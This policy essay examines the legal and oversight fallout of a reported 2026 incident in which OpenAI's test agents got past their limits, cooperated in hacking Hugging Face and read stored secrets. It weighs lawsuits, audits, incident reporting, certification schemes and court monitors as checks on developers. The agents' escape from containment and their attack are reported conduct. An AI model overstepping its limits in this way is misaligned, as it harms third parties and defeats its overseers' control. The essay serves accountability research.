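Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 "recorded events", and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* puts the number at about 17,600. These events are not separate attacks, since a single break-in can leave hundreds of such entries in a log. A judge would probably be reluctant to fine a company for each one.

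OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about its testing could cost it much more than the attack. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. But California would have to show how many people OpenAI's statements reached, and a blog post about testing is different from a brochure for a medical implant.

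### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It says that since the attack it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. It isn't a legal defence, but it raises a fair worry about incentives. OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself. If companies are sued only when they count their failures, developers will learn to count fewer of them. METR had a similar worry when it wrote its report.

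The best answer is to make disclosure compulsory, so that companies are also punished for staying silent. California's subpoena compels disclosure from one company. Judges would also help by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly, which they can do because the $2,500 penalty is a maximum.

OpenAI could also argue that the incident was the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", as it wrote in its own report. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions are partly right. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before, and some of the flaws they used were unknown. But OpenAI knew by early July that its agents had got past their limits, and it resumed the tests anyway. A court needs to find only that harm of this general kind was likely, not that the company could have predicted this exact attack.

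Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't simply blame the agents. Companies can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so the dispute returns to the missed warnings. The statute refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and OpenAI might argue that this wording doesn't fit a suit by the state. It would fit a suit by Hugging Face much better.

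The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued before the state did, in a case WIRED reported on in September. A private group is at a big disadvantage because it can't subpoena a company's records before suing and, unlike the attorney general, must show a loss of its own under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Speed, information and changes

Only people inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and they got their first warning more than six weeks before it began. Alabama issued a subpoena about six weeks after the attack ended, and California sued 18 weeks after it ended. Internal review could have acted in time but failed, mainly because the warnings didn't reach anyone who was both able and willing to stop the test.

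OpenAI moved quickly once its staff took an alarm seriously. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. Even a committee that can meet within an hour can't supervise agents like these unless it has decided beforehand when staff must stop them.

The public has learned far more about the attack from OpenAI's report and METR's inquiry than from the states. Both describe what the agents did, sometimes hour by hour. They do not explain how the company made its decisions, including why the May observation led to no action, what the on-call staff knew in June, and who approved restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes, and METR agreed not to examine them.

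California can demand this information through discovery. It has already obtained the number of incidents, which OpenAI hadn't published. But OpenAI's lawyers hired some of the outside experts who investigated the attack, and the company may argue that this makes their work confidential. If the case settles early, the public may never see the emails.

OpenAI has made almost all the changes so far. It isolated its tests more strictly, extended its monitoring, and began building a way to halt a whole class of tests at once. It did most of this before any state had sued. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason, along with embarrassment, worried customers and a sincere wish not to attack anyone else, but there's no way to measure how much each contributed.

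But OpenAI chose these measures and can drop them. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and if a competitor is about to launch in two years, somebody at the company may suggest monitoring only the riskiest tests again. If California wins an order requiring OpenAI to monitor every test in which a model uses tools, management will have to ask a judge before cutting back.

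## How legal pressure and outside auditors change internal review

California is suing OpenAI, so a lawyer may read its safety staff's emails aloud in court. This could make managers take written warnings more seriously or prefer that nobody write them down. There is little evidence about either effect at AI developers, but researchers have studied similar questions in industries with enough companies to compare.

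### A safety programme without sanctions

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American industry set up Responsible Care, a programme to improve its safety and environmental record. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

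The codes covered how companies organised their work, but not what they had to achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives the example of the pollution code, which required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year, and nobody outside had to check the grade. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

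King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using federally required emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, so they could see whether a company was getting cleaner or dirtier relative to similar ones.

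The companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers when it began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The second finding is less certain, because membership had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that method can only estimate the effect of membership from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The study is therefore decent evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

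The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it.

They also describe how such a programme can create a "smoke screen". A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like companies with good records. The same could happen with AI safety committees. If every developer has one, a customer can't tell whether a particular committee reads the test logs or approves whatever management sends it.

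American nuclear operators had a more successful programme. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. It twice sent an assessment to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox think the threat of regulatory action may explain the institute's success, but they point out that it also dealt with fewer companies, which competed less. AI is similar to nuclear power in the number of companies, but its companies compete harder.

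Responsible Care later changed. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that a defender of the programme said the old codes had gone and members now had a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report partly credited his research with Lenox for improving Responsible Care. If so, two outsiders using public data helped get the industry to check its own programme. AI developers publish no comparable data. Under SB 53, they send summaries of risk from internal use to a state office, and each company decides what to measure.

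### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a company's promise to police itself led to better compliance. They used a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were less likely to keep it.

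The first two findings can both be true, even though regulators who watch closely can also punish. A company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. Once it has, the manager who made the promise has less reason to pay for keeping it. Regular inspection continues after the promise, and it reassures a careful company that its competitors can't save money by cheating.

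OpenAI announced many of its current safeguards in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while state attorneys general were writing to it and preparing investigations. If AI developers behave like these facilities, somebody should check those promises especially carefully. It is far from certain that they do, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions much more easily than whether a safety committee asked good questions.

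Regulators don't choose which facilities to inspect at random, either. They probably inspect suspicious ones more often, which could make inspection look less useful than it is. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Judges who accept a procedure as proof

Law can also weaken internal review if judges reward companies for having a procedure without asking whether it works. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) reports that this happened in American discrimination law.

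The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about how employers had to comply. Companies responded by creating complaint procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. Companies came to see these measures as signs of a law-abiding employer, and courts later did too. Edelman and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means.

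A study of about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of an organization's internal procedure as evidence of fair treatment, without examining how the procedure worked.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), a follow-up using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman report that employers won much more often when judges relied uncritically on these procedures. This may be partly because judges mention a procedure when the employer already has a strong case. The opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle before a judge writes one.

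In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave employers a further reason to have such procedures. It let them defend against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to complain. This defense is sensible if the procedure works, but if employees avoid the procedure because they expect retaliation, their failure to complain can help the employer in court.

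AI developers could use their safety committees in the same way. In the invented case, if the woman poisoned with the model's help sued the developer, the developer's lawyers would tell the jury that the safety committee had approved the launch. OpenAI made a similar argument outside court when it answered The Midas Project's first complaint partly by pointing to its Safety Advisory Group's agreement.

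The poisoned woman's lawyer should ask whether the committee knew that the biological-weapons test was a month old, how often the committee had delayed a launch, and who could overrule it. The lawyer can get all of these answers through discovery. But if judges accept the committee's approval without asking these questions, a developer can get much of the legal benefit of internal review from a committee that never objects.

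### Why lawyers discourage written warnings

The engineer who noticed the outdated test might email her manager that "we have not tested the model we are about to sell". That warning could save lives, but if he ignores it and somebody gets hurt, it could also be the best evidence against the company.

A plaintiff can also present a company's own policies as the standard of care it set for itself, as Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI*. A developer that promised to test every final version may therefore look more careless after skipping a test than a competitor that promised nothing. Och, a lawyer who defends companies, still advises them to write policies, but realistic ones that they can show they follow.

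A hypothetical example shows why a company might still prefer not to record near misses. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $5 billion of damage to other people. If its engineers write down every near miss, the company can fix more faults and halve that chance to 1%. But the records double the victims' chance of winning full compensation after an accident, from 30% to 60%.

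| | No written records | Written records |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that victims win | 30% | 60% |
| Expected harm to other people | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected damages the company pays | $30 million | $30 million |

The records would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the company's expected legal bill would stay the same. A company that considers only that bill won't keep records if doing so costs anything. If victims' chance of winning rose to 80%, keeping records would increase the expected bill by $10 million. A real company would also lose customers and staff after an accident, so it has other reasons to learn from its mistakes.

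A company that worries about its records may try to avoid leaving a paper trail. In 2024 a federal judge in an antitrust case criticised the lengths Google had gone to in doing so. Google had taught employees to copy lawyers on sensitive emails, and for years it had let many internal chats delete automatically after a day.

Copying a lawyer on a message offers less protection than some employees think. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them. The engineer's question to a company lawyer about the outdated test might stay secret, but the company would still have to disclose the date of the test.

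A lack of records can hurt a developer too, because it needs them to prove that it took care. Och points out that records of model versions and human review can help a defendant dispute causation. A large developer also can't stop keeping records altogether, because SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments. Lawyers probably have the most influence over informal warnings, which no law requires anyone to write.

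### Protecting reports without hiding evidence

Hospitals have the same problem when doctors review a colleague's mistake, so nearly every American state protects the records of peer review committees from discovery in malpractice cases. In theory, this lets doctors speak more openly, but the injured patient may never learn that the committee thought her surgeon was careless.

Congress extended this idea in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send error reports to registered patient safety organisations, which look for patterns and suggest improvements. The reports and analysis are privileged, with a few exceptions. The act doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other documents the hospital keeps for separate reasons.

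Hospitals and patients have disagreed about where that line falls. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. A hospital later argued that the federal act let it withhold some of them, but the Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the act didn't protect reports that state law already required. A similar rule would prevent an AI developer from hiding a required test result by attaching it to a confidential report.

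Secrecy would probably harm the victim of an AI accident more than it harms a patient. A patient can get her own chart and show it to another doctor, but the poisoned woman has no record of how the developer tested its model, and the developer owns nearly all the evidence.

Aviation mostly protects the person who reports, which leaves accident victims in a better position. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

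The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that safety warnings would reach more people. NASA runs it because pilots might not trust the agency that can suspend their licences. It removes the names from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and passengers can still sue the airline.

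An AI version of NASA's incident reporting system could take a report from an engineer who had misconfigured a sandbox, remove the company's name and warn other developers. Competitors could then fix the same mistake before their own agents escaped. The system would also need to protect the engineer from her employer, which NASA's doesn't do. The test logs would remain available to anyone harmed by the mistake.

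American courts have a modest rule that encourages companies to fix problems. A plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. After an accident involving its sandboxes, for example, OpenAI could improve them without giving most plaintiffs an easy argument that it had been careless.

### Who the auditor works for

An outside auditor can check whether a safety committee works, instead of leaving a court to find out after an accident. But an auditor who depends on the company for future work may, like the committee's members, be afraid of displeasing it.

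In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's real condition, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by making a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. It also created a board to inspect the auditors.

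*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence that these details matter, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less.

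The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment method alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous. But an auditor doesn't need much technical judgement to report the date of a test, and a second auditor could easily catch a false date.

An auditor would need the original test log, the date of the final model and the record of who approved the launch. A summary written by the product team could leave out all three. Gomez and colleagues describe the outside checks that developers now buy as mostly security certificates and tests of particular models, which don't cover whether management followed the safety framework.

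How the auditor handles a bad finding matters as much as its access to information. Under a useful American rule for financial auditors, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must formally report it to the board if the directors don't deal with it properly. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must do so.

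Under a rule like this, a developer's directors couldn't hide a finding that management had skipped a required test, because the attorney general would hear about it within days. Without such a rule, the chief executive might ignore even an excellent audit report.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers might accept demanding audits more willingly if they got something in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over what other people do with their models.

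A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer in tort. The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards.

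Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. If a fraudster phones thousands of people, his victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that because people can use intelligence for almost anything, a court could find almost any misuse of AI foreseeable, and juries without technical expertise would end up setting the industry's standards. He also notes that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims.

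The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can test whether its model can teach a novice to make a biological weapon and add safeguards, while a phone company doesn't usually test its phones for this and can do little to prevent it. Ball would answer that a specialist certifier can demand those precautions better than a jury can, and before anyone gets hurt.

The woman in the restaurant would lose her claim unless she could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Deliberately skipping a required test might qualify, but a badly designed test probably wouldn't. Ball suggests a possible compromise, ending the protection above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage, but the harm from poisoning 40 people could easily fall below that limit.

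The proposal could still give the developer a good reason to run the test. Suppose the developer's protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million, and it would lose all of that if an auditor found that it had skipped the test. Running the test costs $20 million in delay, so the developer would save money on average by running it if the auditor had more than a 10% chance of catching the omission. A competent auditor who compared dates would probably have a much higher chance of catching it.

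However, the developer would also choose its certifier, and could prefer a lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer that certifier had approved would then lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. But officials may hesitate to use a penalty that hits innocent companies. The power to fine the certifier or suspend a single certificate would give them more realistic options.

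The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders. He wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under his scheme.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, asked the public how to make AI companies accountable. Its report *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes a warning from The Future Society, a think tank, about "liability-washing", in which a company buys an audit mainly to avoid liability. The group also opposed making auditors fully liable for accidents, because this would assume that auditors know how to detect new kinds of risk. It preferred that developers, auditors and the companies that use the models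 share liability.

As first introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 was close to Ball's idea. It would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped those developers defend themselves in some injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would originally have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditor misconduct. A public register would help the state identify bad auditors, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable auditor on the list.

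### Annual audits and invited evaluators

Illinois takes a more direct approach in SB 315, which provides for annual audits. A developer can't cancel a required audit because a launch is running late. But an annual audit would usually find the outdated test after customers had been using the model for months. It could still uncover a pattern, and managers who expect an audit may behave better before it begins. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, with an audit every six months, would have shortened the delay but not eliminated it.

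An evaluator who works inside the company all year could find the problem before launch. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR had already learned how much a short visit can miss when it spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Both companies have started to deliver. Anthropic has given METR's staff employee-like access, and OpenAI admitted four outside evaluators in November. One of OpenAI's evaluators might well notice that a test was out of date, but their first assignment wouldn't include finding out who decided to launch anyway.

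The two companies issued the invitations and can withdraw them. An evaluator who worries about losing her invitation may therefore soften a criticism, and METR admitted that this worry had affected parts of its report. But withdrawing an invitation after such a public promise would be embarrassing, and an evaluator who left in protest would get a lot of attention. This gives her some power, as long as her contract lets her explain why she left.

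The White House Accord applies a looser version of the idea to more companies. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord therefore has the weakness that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care, since a company can sign without changing much. But its signatories are few and very visible, so journalists can at least ask each one to name its auditor. A company that falsely told the public it had completed an audit could also face a claim for deception, even though the accord isn't binding.

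### Monitors with a court behind them

A judge can go further and send an outsider into a company that doesn't want one. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise ebook prices, and later appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to check how the company trained its staff to obey competition law. Apple, which had to pay him, objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives, and tried to have him removed.

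Apple failed to get its court-appointed monitor removed because only the court could remove him. If Apple had invited an evaluator itself, it would probably have dismissed him within a month. When the judge ended the monitorship in 2015, the Justice Department said that Apple had never really cooperated with the monitor but had still improved its compliance programme.

| | Ball's certifier | Embedded evaluator | Court-appointed monitor |
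|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | A judge |
| Who can end the arrangement | The developer or the certifier | The developer | A judge |
| What a company risks by refusing to cooperate | Its protection from some lawsuits | Its reputation | Punishment for contempt of court |

Many other monitors come from settlements between companies and prosecutors. The company usually proposes several candidates, prosecutors approve one, and the company pays the monitor. The monitor reports to the government, which can revive the criminal case if the company breaks the agreement.

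Companies get such monitors only after serious misconduct, and can sometimes negotiate to avoid them. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX and accept a monitor for three years. A federal judge rejected the deal, partly because it gave the court too little say in choosing the monitor. A new agreement in 2025 let Boeing avoid the guilty plea and hire its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge thought this agreement did too little to make Boeing accountable, but concluded he had to let prosecutors drop the case.

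The public may learn little from a monitor. In 2017, an appeals court ruled that a monitor's report on HSBC's controls against money laundering could stay secret after a customer of the bank asked to see it. One argument for secrecy is that a detailed report could help criminals exploit the bank's weaknesses, and a report on an AI developer's security could help hackers in the same way. A monitor could publish a summary of whether the company ran its required tests, without explaining how to defeat its safeguards.

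In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, a judge could appoint a monitor to check that OpenAI obeyed an order to change its testing. Ten people who each worked 2,000 hours a year at Bromwich's rate would cost $22 million a year, or about five hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. Paying them would be easier than finding ten people who understand how to contain the most capable models and don't want a job at the company they are checking.
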